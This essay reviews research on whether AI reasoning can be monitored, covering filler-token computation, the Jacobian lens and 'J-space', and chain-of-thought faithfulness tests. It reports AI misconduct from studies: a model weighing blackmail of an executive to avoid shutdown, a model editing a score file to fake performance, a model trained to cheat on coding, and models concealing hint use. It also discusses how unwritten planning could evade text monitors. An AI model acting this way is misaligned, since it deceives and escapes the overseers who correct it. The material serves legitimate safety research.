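A model can also do more unwritten computation when it has more tokens to process, even if they are meaningless "filler tokens". For example, a tester might put the numbers from 1 to 300 between a question and the model's answer.

The filler gives the network more positions, and at each one the network can attend to the question and compute something about it. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog explains that the model can read those results from the key-value cache when it produces its answer. The commenter adds that filler placed before the question wouldn't help, because a position can't attend to later ones.

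To find out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, a network can check each group of three separately. It could divide the groups among a hundred filler positions, check them all at the same time, and collect the results at the end. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau et al., 2024) found that on certain tasks filler tokens can help a transformer as much as a written chain of thought. But it also noted that commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. The paper left open whether this was a limitation of transformers in general or whether larger models would learn to use filler.

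Later models did learn to use filler tokens. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research required models to answer fairly easy competition problems immediately. Adding filler raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0000004). Many other recent models also improved.

Repeating the problem several times also helped. The repeats give the network extra positions in the same way, and they probably also help because every word in the second copy can draw on the complete question. In the first copy, a word can draw only on the words before it, so the network may process the given numbers before it reaches the instructions for using them.

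Filler might instead work by changing how the model approaches the question. A commenter on an earlier post, *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens*, suggested that strange-looking input could make a model try harder. Opus 4.5 scored 51.1% with Greenblatt's original prompt, which included a sentence explaining the filler. It scored the same when the prompt described the filler as distracting, and 50.4% without the explanation, so the explanation probably wasn't responsible for the improvement.

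The results for Astra are stronger evidence for extra computation. On competition mathematics, it scored 77% without filler. Ten filler tokens added 2 percentage points, 50 added 6.5, 100 added 9.5, 500 added 12, and 1,000 added about the same as 500. Ten tokens should be enough to signal that a question is unusual, so the signal alone shouldn't produce the further gains. But ten tokens lowered Astra's score by 14 points on multiple-choice-style questions about scheming that had numerical answers.

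These gains also mean that ordinary no-CoT tests underestimate what models can do in practice. An agent's context usually contains thousands of tokens of files, instructions and earlier actions, and the model may use some of those positions for computation, as it uses filler tokens in experiments.

### Why filler adds little depth

Adding filler gives a network more positions but not more layers, so the number of layers still limits the longest chain of dependent steps it can compute.

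Filler tokens add little opaque serial depth under the formula from Sheffield and colleagues. For a model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192, a 200-token question gives a depth of 4,620. Adding 500 filler tokens raises the depth by less than 3%, to 4,740, but more than triples the number of positions available for computation.

This argument assumes that someone other than the model chose the filler. If the model chooses the tokens, its choice between two meaningless words can carry information back to the bottom layer, and a long series of such choices could carry a long chain of reasoning. The text would then encode that reasoning, even if it looked like filler to a reader.

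Multi-hop questions test depth more directly. To name the capital of the country where a certain author was born, a model has to retrieve the country and then the capital. Without a chain of thought, it has to do both as computation moves up through the layers. It must retrieve the capital in later layers than the country, so it may have stored both facts and still fail because the second is in too early a layer. Greenblatt found that recent models can still often combine two facts in this way, and sometimes three.

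Models can manage longer chains when each step is a simple lookup. On a benchmark with up to ten lookups, where each result determines the next lookup, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra 100%. This shows that Astra can use a good part of its depth for consecutive steps when the steps are easy. The result doesn't conflict with the bounded-depth argument, because dozens of layers are more than enough for ten steps.

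### What this means for unwritten planning

A monitor has to catch harmful plans, and success on mathematics problems is only indirect evidence about such plans. People who have looked at these results disagree about how worrying they are.

The pessimists point out that in four minutes, a person in a restricted environment could decide to try to get out, consider which actions would look innocent, and pick one that also reveals a weakness. If a model can do this without writing, its chain of thought may contain only the ordinary task. An agent can also repeat this thinking many times during a long job. Its own actions help it keep track, because a file it opened for a hidden reason stays in the text and looks like any other file.

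Astra improved from 36% to 85% on questions about strategic scheming, which suggests that its ability to answer questions without a chain of thought isn't confined to mathematics, though answering a question about scheming is much easier than carrying out a scheme.

Monitors would be much less effective without the written plan. In some of the suite's benchmarks, a model judges whether another agent's behaviour was sabotage. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases, Astra caught 99% of the sabotage when it could read the agent's chain of thought and actions, but only 54% when it could read just the actions.

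Sceptics reply that a 50% horizon exaggerates what a model can do reliably. In the fit that gave Astra a 50% horizon of 19 minutes, its 80% horizon was only about 1.5 minutes. A secret plan may involve many decisions, and a model that gets half of them wrong is likely to give itself away or fail. If a plan needed five correct decisions in a row, and the model had an 80% chance of getting each one right, the plan would work about a third of the time.

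In an ordinary transformer, ten separate four-minute thoughts also don't add up to forty minutes of continuous planning unless the model writes down its conclusions. The model could put hints to itself into its actions, but the monitor could then find them. Astra's weak results on sudoku and KenKen support the sceptics too, if making a new plan resembles solving a puzzle in which every choice limits the next. These results are less reassuring if the model can recall a suitable plan from its training.

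According to 凤凰网科技, AISI thinks monitoring is still useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

Much of this disagreement arises because people have different harms in mind. A secret project lasting months would take far more planning than any model has been shown to do without a chain of thought, so the sceptics are probably right about that case for now. But leaving a flaw in code or skipping a safety check may take only a few minutes of thought, and sometimes much less.

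## Shared and local processing inside the network

Tests without a chain of thought measure how much a model can do in its activations, but they don't show how it does it. Researchers who trace the activations have found that the network makes some unwritten results widely available and uses others for one narrow purpose.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

A person adding 36 and 59 on paper usually adds 6 and 9, writes down the 5, carries the 1 and then adds the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that researchers traced the same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and found a different method. One path through the network estimates the size of the answer, while a parallel path works out the last digit exactly.

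The rough path gives an estimate near 92. The exact path uses the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the network gets the right answer without carrying a digit.

When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations written by people, but had to learn to do arithmetic in its activations without such examples. The explanation is false, but the model isn't necessarily hiding something, because the part of the network that produces explanations may have no access to the method.

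This computation is local because its intermediate results, "near 92" and "ends in 5", do little besides help pick the digits of the answer. The same memorised fact also helps the model in unrelated texts, for instance when it predicts the next entry in a table of astronomical measurements. A computation can be useful in many texts and still be local, as long as only a few later steps use its result each time.

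### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal results that a model could put into words, then tested whether the rest of the network also uses them. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in one layer's activations would affect the tokens the model produces from then on.

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. If a function turns three numbers into two, its Jacobian has six entries, and each entry gives the rate at which one output changes as one input changes. For the lens, the inputs are the numbers in the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The outputs are the numbers at the final layer, at the same position or a later one, t′. The researchers computed these tables for 1,000 passages of 128 tokens and averaged them:

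J(ℓ) = average over passages, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The same pattern of activations can have different effects in different texts. In a question about legs, a pattern for "spider" may push the model towards the answer 8, and in a story about a cellar it may push towards something else. Averaging over many texts cancels out most of these particular effects and leaves the pattern's general tendency to make the word "spider" more likely at some point.

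To read an activation h(ℓ), the researchers multiply it by this average table and then treat the result as if it had come from the last layer:

readout(ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ)))

W is the model's matrix for scoring tokens, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The readout is a ranked list of tokens. In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the readouts contained "arithmetic" and "math" at earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven". In the last few layers they contained "edly", the token the model was about to write. The model wrote only the copied sentence.

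Each token has its own vector at each layer, which is its row in W · J(ℓ). There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so adding up enough of these vectors can produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time. They define the J-space as the set of points reachable by adding positive multiples of k token vectors, with k usually no more than 25. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest such point, and the remainder is the activation minus that point.

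Suppose a network had only two dimensions and three token vectors, (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1). With k = 2, every point in the plane would be in the J-space. With k = 1, the J-space would be three rays, one along each vector. The activation (3, 4) would then split into a J-space component of (0, 4) and a remainder of (3, 0).

In the Claude models, the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in activations at any layer. It carries recognisable content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. In earlier layers, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack content that the model could say or the lens fails to read it.

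### Swapping one concept for another

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) tests whether a readout merely reflects a decision that the network makes elsewhere. The paper compares such a readout to a scoreboard, which can be edited without changing the game. The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was at the top of the readout. When they replaced the "Soccer" vector with an equal amount of "Rugby" and changed nothing else, the model answered "Rugby".

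This still doesn't show that the J-space is special, because other directions that represent rugby might work just as well. To check, the researchers built a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about rugby", for example, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Then they split each vector into its J-space component, which held a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder, which held about 93%. They repeated the swaps with each part:

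| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new item reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| The token vectors from the lens | 88% |
| The J-space component of the concept vector | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 0% |

In the last row, the researchers held the relevant J-space values at their normal level at every layer and position, so that later layers could not recompute the concept and write it into the J-space. This removed the remainder's small effect. In a related experiment, they inserted a concept while the model was reading a question and then asked it to report any inserted thought. The same restriction reduced the remainder's effect nearly to zero.

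The researchers scaled all the swaps to the same size, so the comparison shows which directions matter for what the model reports, but not how strongly such a small component acts at its natural size.

Information outside the J-space still affects what the model writes. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages whose next word had to fit the past tense. When they asked it to continue a passage, it chose a fitting word, but "past" never appeared in the readouts. When they asked it when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. The network uses the tense in both cases, but the name of the tense enters the J-space only when the question requires it.

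A word can also rise in the J-space with little matching change in the rest of the model's processing. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, "Python" rose in the readouts. But a separate measure of whether the model was processing Python code, with the J-space part removed, barely changed. So a word in the J-space may describe something hypothetical.

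### Unwritten steps in reasoning

The J-space also holds intermediate results that the model needs to reach an answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model first has to identify the animal. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the answer that fit the replacement 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

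Swapping "spider" took effect earlier than swapping "8", by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal to find the number. If the "spider" vector already contained some of the answer "8", and the swap changed the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

The J-space was less dominant here than in the naming task. The researchers again represented the unwritten step without using the lens, then split that representation into a J-space component and a remainder. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they held the concept's J-space values fixed, swapping the remainder worked in 6%. An intermediate result can apparently be outside the J-space at first and enter it before the next step uses it.

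Longer calculations leave a visible sequence of intermediate results. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any working, 21 reached the top of the readout about 71% of the way through the network. The next result, 42, followed about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 came in the final layers. This sequence is as expected from the bounded-depth argument, and it also fits with the addition of 36 and 59. The network may share a sum while keeping the steps that produced it local, though the researchers traced the two calculations in different models.

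To test whether several computations read the same result, Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" on questions about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap led to the correct answer for China each time. This shouldn't have worked if the network kept a separate copy of the country for each type of question. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Country swaps succeeded most often, in 42 of 48 cases at normal strength. All 48 number-word swaps failed. The model may handle small whole numbers outside the J-space or represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for the number tokens.

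### What still works without the J-space

Many tasks don't depend on the J-space, so its contents can tell us something about what kind of processing needs to be shared. Researchers showed the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then said that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when a French sentence had been inserted.

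A similar pattern held for the model's count of characters in a line. While the model continued a passage with fixed-width lines, no numbers appeared in the readouts, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the count, the model answered "F" without the swap and "S" with it, so the count had passed through the J-space even though no number appeared in the output.

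Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest J-space vectors at every position across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for tokens the model was about to output, so that they weren't just deleting its answers. Performance on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and fact extraction barely changed. Performance on multi-step questions dropped to near zero when they removed the vectors from the widest range of layers. The model's summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

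The model's performance on school mathematics problems declined much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. The researchers attribute this to the model's ability to write down intermediate steps instead of holding them in the J-space. If so, written working and the J-space are partial substitutes, and a model with a more capable J-space would have less need to write its steps where a monitor can read them.

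We can't yet say in advance which tasks will need the J-space. The researchers contrast flexible reasoning with automatic processing, but they also suggest that a task could be defined as automatic if it works without the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be circular, and it wouldn't help predict whether a new kind of misbehaviour will show up there. Some of their results are also unintuitive. The model could still answer multiple-choice knowledge questions after the J-space was removed, but it did worse on open-ended trivia questions.

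### How widely the network shares the J-space

The network's weights also suggest that many parts of it use the J-space. In the middle layers, the feed-forward parts amplify J-space vectors about ten times as strongly as random directions. Anthropic also reports that far more components read from and write to the J-space than read from and write to ordinary patterns, about a hundred times as many in some parts of the network.

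Attention seems to carry these results from one position to another. Gurnee and colleagues looked for attention heads, the parallel comparisons within an attention layer, that copy J-space vectors strongly and accurately. Switching off the 1% that did this best changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the same number of random heads. But it reduced the rate at which the model could report an inserted concept from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not reduce it.

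Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research, a non-profit organisation, question whether this amounts to a single shared workspace. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they argue that the lens selects vectors with large effects on the output, so it would not be surprising if those vectors also had large effects inside the network, perhaps through several unrelated mechanisms. They accept that the original paper provides strong evidence for a privileged set of representations, but want more evidence that the set forms one connected stream.

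Their objection weakens the evidence from the weights but does less to explain the Spanish experiment, where the same swap completely changed some answers and left the continuation unchanged. A loose collection would still be useful for monitoring, but someone monitoring one part of it would have less reason to expect the rest to appear there.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the lens. The researchers fed the model artificial inputs that blended two country names. In early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From about the layer where the J-space begins to carry content, they settled sharply on one country or the other. Dehaene and colleagues, who had asked for a test of this kind, see the result as a sign of limited capacity. As part of the same set of commentaries, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced some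 of the findings on a model with published weights.

The J-space's capacity is hard to state as one number. About 25 token vectors are typically active at once, but many are near-duplicates, such as "whale", "fish" and "ocean" after the word "shark". When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any point, and one or two in any single layer.

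Separate tasks can interfere with each other. The researchers had the model copy a sentence while thinking about citrus fruits and working out 3² − 2. Words for the fruits and the answer to the calculation rarely appeared at the same token. The answer appeared somewhere in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the calculation was the only extra task. A model planning secretly while doing other work might face similar interference. But these tasks were small, and the model still managed both most of the time.

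### Training on reflections that the model doesn't write

If a model reasons silently with the same representations it uses to speak, training it to say something in a certain situation should change how it behaves there even when it says nothing. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

Researchers had Haiku 4.5 work on 10,000 tasks and stopped each attempt partway through. They then asked a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and had the model write a reflection, with twenty principles from Anthropic's guidelines for Claude in its context. Next, they removed the principles and trained the model only on the text of the reflections. The training never rewarded the model for acting honestly in the tasks themselves, and the later tests didn't ask it to reflect.

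One test used 27 records of an agent that had failed to find a bug in some software and inserted a fake one. The model had to summarise the agent's progress, and a second model scored the summary from 0 for a plain admission to 1 for presenting the fake bug as real. The average score fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after it. After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" were also more common in the J-space before the model began its summary. When the researchers removed the vectors for 176 such words, the average rose to 0.22. The same removal left the average at 0.25 for the model before this training.

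In the other test, the model played professional roles with hidden instructions to mislead the user. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing 63 related vectors raised the trained model's score to 0.23, but it also raised the untrained model's score from 0.38 to 0.48. So the result is less specific, and part of the improvement must come from something other than these words. The fabrication test is better evidence that the words affect the model's behaviour.

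### Written, sayable and unsayable

For monitoring purposes, the results of a model's computation fall into three groups. Some appear in the text. Some are in the J-space, where the model could put them into words but hasn't. The rest shape the output, but the model can't report them.

| Layer | Example | Monitor that reads only the text | Monitor that reads activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | "This looks like a test" in the chain of thought | Can read it | Can often find it too |
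| Sayable but unwritten | "Fake" in the J-space while the model reads staged emails | Misses it | Can find it with the Jacobian lens |
| Not sayable | The character count while the model is breaking lines | Misses it | Needs a detector for that property |

The usual detector for the bottom row is a linear probe, which learns to recognise one property from examples. It can find information outside the J-space, but only if a researcher thinks to look for it. A probe may also detect information that the network contains but never uses.

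Information can move between layers, as the character count did when the researchers asked about it. An auditor might use this by asking a model a question and reading its activations before it answers. But the question also changes what the model computes, so the activations wouldn't necessarily show what was in the J-space before the question.

Anthropic has tried the lens on cases that might be hard to monitor from text alone. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 manages a company's emails and discovers that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, its J-space contained "leverage" and "threat", along with "fake" and "fictional". Removing vectors for words like "fake" and "fictional" reduced the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test from 71% to 3%, and raised the number of blackmail attempts from 0 to 13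 in 180 runs. A reader of the chain of thought would usually have seen the model's suspicion that the scenario was a test, but the text could not have shown that this suspicion was preventing some of the blackmail.

During an audit, Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that held the score. "Manipulation" appeared in the readout as the model typed the false values. A monitor that checks actions could also have caught the edit, so the readout is mainly useful as evidence about whether the model recognised what it was doing.

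The lens has a clearer advantage when nothing looks wrong. The researchers applied it to a model that other Anthropic researchers had deliberately trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, they forced the reply to begin with "I" and read the J-space at that word. The words "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were prominent in this model's J-space and essentially absent from a normal model's. The signal was weaker when the model chose its own opening words.

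### Reading activations alongside the chain of thought

The Jacobian lens needs little enough computation for routine monitoring. Once the researchers have computed the average table for a layer, each readout takes little more than one matrix multiplication. But Gurnee and colleagues don't consider the lens sufficient on its own. A model that has practised some form of misbehaviour often enough might carry it out automatically, the way it handles line breaks, without the plan ever entering the J-space.

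The readouts are also crude. They contain only single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black", and some lists make no sense to the researchers. Even a clear list doesn't show how its words are related. "Leverage" and "executive" could mean that the model is considering blackmail, or that it has noticed someone else could commit it.

To find longer terms, the researchers built a vector for each chosen word from activations on passages that stop just before it. This method could read "blackmail" directly, but it needs a list of words in advance and sometimes skips intermediate steps and goes to the answer. They also trained a model to describe activations in short phrases. For the email scenario, it produced "blackmail him by revealing", which is much easier to interpret than a list of fragments. The model recovered only about 31% of the variation in the activations, measured with all directions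 on the same scale.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, are meant to describe the whole activation. One model turns the activation into text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text. A closer reconstruction implies that the text captured more of the activation. But because the two models learn together, the text may include false statements that help the reconstruction. A fluent description of an activation can therefore mislead, much as a fluent explanation of arithmetic can.

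Gurnee and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 94,000 positions in test conversations with Opus 4.6. The autoencoder method flagged 198 of them as showing unspoken awareness of being tested. A lens score based only on the words "fictional" and "simulation" ranked a flagged position above an unflagged one about 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But because flagged positions are so rare, even a detector that wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would raise about 940 false alarms, nearly five for every position that the autoencoder method flagged.

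An automated auditor also used the tools to judge 18 claims about what was going on inside the model in six conversations. With the lens, it did about as well as with the autoencoder on four of the six. In one of the other two, the model replied in Russian to a message in English. The autoencoder's output indicated that the model had represented the user as Russian from the start, before the message mentioned vodka. The lens showed nothing Russian at those early positions, and the auditor lost points for saying so. But the answer key came from the autoencoder study, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the lens missed a real representation or the autoencoder's output described one that wasn't there.

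Gurnee and colleagues suggest using the lens to scan many conversations and flag some for review. They regard it as a useful but incomplete addition to other auditing tools.

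## Tests of whether the written reasoning drives the answer

Developers mostly monitor text, so they need to know whether a model's answer depends on what it writes. Researchers test this by adding something to the prompt that sways the answer and checking whether the model mentions it, by altering the reasoning partway through, and by reading the answer from the activations before the model writes it.

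### Planting a hint

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues put hints into prompts, such as a suggested answer. Models often followed the hints, but their written reasoning gave other reasons for their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, using six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

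In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar experiment on 12 models with published weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each type of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. One type attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor. With this hint, the models switched to the professor's answer in 2,034 of 5,976 cases. In about 1,100 of those, a judge model found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's role, so the disclosure rate was 1,100 / 2,034, or 54%.

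The disclosure rate excludes the other 3,942 answers because the hint had no visible effect on them. A model that ignored the professor's hint has no influence to disclose. Counting these answers as failures to disclose would lower the rate to 18% and give models lower scores the more often they resisted hints. But the exclusion also leaves out cases where the hint only raised a model's confidence in an answer it would have given anyway.

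Across five types of written hint, the models switched 10,276 times and disclosed the hint in 7,161 (70%) of those cases. The disclosure rate was lowest (36%) when the hint was a claim that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation, and highest (79%) when it was a claim that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key. This is mildly good news for monitoring, since a developer would usually care more about the unauthorised access. Rates for individual models ranged from 40% to 90%, and model size explained little of the difference.

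These numbers depend heavily on the details of the test. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge probably accepted more as an acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model. The rate for the professor hint was 97% instead of 54% with a second classifier, which accepted any text with a phrase about what a professor said or believed. So nearly all the texts mentioned the professor, but only about half made clear that the answer depended on the professor's view. A monitor might infer that dependence from the mention alone.

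The text the monitor reads also matters. In a rougher keyword count, about 88% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, compared with 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the reasoning texts and none of the answers referred to it.

### Cutting the text short or inserting an error

A hint test can show that a model left out something that influenced its answer, but not whether what it did write made any difference. Researchers test that by changing the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had a 175-billion-parameter model reason about multiple-choice questions, usually in three to six sentences. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. If it gave the same answer with none of its reasoning as with all of it, the written reasoning had probably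 made no difference.

The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning, and in one example the model clearly used the altered text. The question said that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two numbers and correctly got 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model continued from there to 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

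For each task, the researchers plotted how often the model gave its original answer against how much of the original text remained, and measured the area above the curve. An area of 0 means that the answer never changed, and a larger area means that it depended more on the text. Four of the eight tasks show the range:

| Task | Area when cutting the text short | Area when inserting a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
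|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The reasoning changed the model's answer on more than 60% of the algebra problems but on less than 10% of the school science questions. On the logic questions, it often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy.

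On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after reasoning than one with 175 billion did, presumably because the larger model could answer more of the questions without help. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) similarly found that, on knowledge questions, models relied more on the written reasoning in lower-resource languages, based on tests that inserted mistakes into the reasoning or paraphrased it. Tests that cut the reasoning short showed no consistent trend.

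Newer models are harder to test with inserted mistakes because they detect the mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) started from problems that nine open-weight models had all solved correctly. They altered each model's reasoning at one of five points and let the model continue from there eight times. Some alterations were errors, such as a false mathematical fact, and others were irrelevant, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia. On most problems, the models still got the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five faulty steps separated by some of their own reasoning.

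The models had read the altered text, although the 2023 method would suggest from their unchanged answers that they had ignored it. After a false claim about multiplying by 9, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. Such expressions of doubt became more common right after an alteration and returned to their usual level within about five sentences. Expressing doubt also seems to help. When the researchers replaced an early step of a logic problem with the start of an unrelated line of reasoning, adding "Wait" after it raised by 21 percentage points the share of problems that the models mostly solved.

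A changed answer is good evidence that the model used the text, but an unchanged answer is ambiguous because the model may have ignored the text or may have read and corrected it. Cutting the text short and requiring an immediate answer avoids this ambiguity because the model can't write a correction first.

### Decoding the answer before the text reaches it

Lanham and colleagues pointed out that they had no separate way to observe the model's internal reasoning. Probes give a partial view of it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from the first part of its reasoning. They trained a probe to predict the answer from the model's activations, stopped the model and forced it to answer, and gave the same text to another language model, which could reply that the text didn't yet point to an answer.

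On MMLU, where most questions need only recall, the probe and the forced answers could often predict DeepSeek-R1's choice from the start, long before the model reading the text could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started low and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe and the text-reading model improved during the reasoning, with 0 meaning equal rates. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.42 on MMLU and 0.01 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B it was 0.44 and 0.23, so about half of the gap remained on the harder questions.

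In one case, R1 answered a multiple-choice question about what the term "New World Order" meant. It wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90% before R1 wrote any of this, and it stayed high throughout. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

That word may be too strong. On one question about Python, the probe had reached 90% confidence in an answer before R1 took into account that the question concerned Python 3, which uses a different syntax, and changed its answer. People also check answers they are fairly sure of, and sometimes they find a mistake. If a probe can decode an answer early, the answer is available to the model, which may still revise it.

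On easy questions, though, the checking rarely improves the answer. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, R1 kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and halved the tokens. So even on hard questions, R1 wrote much of its reasoning after its answer was largely settled.

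R1 backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realisation about half as often per step when the probe was confident throughout. R1 is therefore more likely to be uncertain when it writes that it is having second thoughts. The researchers found no consistent pattern in whether the activations changed before or after the text did.

### Text that rationalises and text that computes

In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues proposed an explanation for why the text matters so much more on hard questions. Some reasoning only rationalises an answer the model has already computed in its activations, while other reasoning is computation the model needs to reach the answer. A model can leave something out of a rationalisation without affecting its answer, but if it leaves a necessary step out of a computation, it will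 probably get the answer wrong.

They tested this with hints that were harder to use. A simple hint gives the answer directly, while a complex one might give it as the letter (X + D) mod 4, with A as 0, B as 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, and their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is C. The Gemini models they tested often followed simple hints without mentioning them. With complex hints, the models chose the hinted answer about as often as they did with no hint, and when they did use the hint, they worked through it openly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly concluded in August 2025 that a model's written reasoning is informative when the reasoning is too complex for the model to do without writing it out.

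In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Dhoot repeated the experiment with 11 models from six families, using questions that each model could answer correctly at least half the time. Even without a hint, a model sometimes picks the option the hint would point to. Simple hints that the models didn't mention raised the rate of picking that option for every model, from an increase of 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 points for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest increase was 5 points.

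This pattern is robust, but it doesn't prove that models are open about using hints because they need to write. A model may ignore a complex hint because it can't decode it or doesn't try to, and then it has no hint use to conceal. Dhoot therefore measured how well each model could decode various hints with and without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could calculate the remainder when 381 × 350 is divided by 4 without writing anything, while most of the other models could not. The models that could do such calculations silently still usually wrote them out. Concealment stayed below 30% for every combination of model, hint type and difficulty, and had little or no relation to whether the model needed to write.

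So necessity explains only part of the pattern, and the rest is the propensity that Korbak and colleagues described, which further training could remove.

Whether a written calculation is rationalising or computing can also change as no-CoT ability grows. One model may need to write out a calculation that its successor can do in a single forward pass. The successor may still write it out even though it doesn't need to. A developer who relies on a model needing to write out its reasoning therefore has to measure what each new model can do without writing.

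### Influences missing from necessary reasoning

Even when a model can't reach the answer without its reasoning, the reasoning may leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models patient records and asked them to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning, so the reasoning could not just justify an answer the model already had.

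They then removed one item from the record, such as the patient's sex, and measured how much less often the model gave the correct diagnosis. The minimum share of correct answers that depended on the item is

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₁ is the rate of correct answers with the item and p₀ is the rate without it. If a model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex and 40% without it, then at least 20% of its correct answers depended on that item. The true share may be higher, because the item may also have influenced answers that the model could have reached in another way.

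For the small model Qwen3-8B, this minimum averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry in the record called "query on thyroxine". The model almost never wrote that either had influenced its diagnosis. Simply repeating the item from the record did not count as an acknowledgement.

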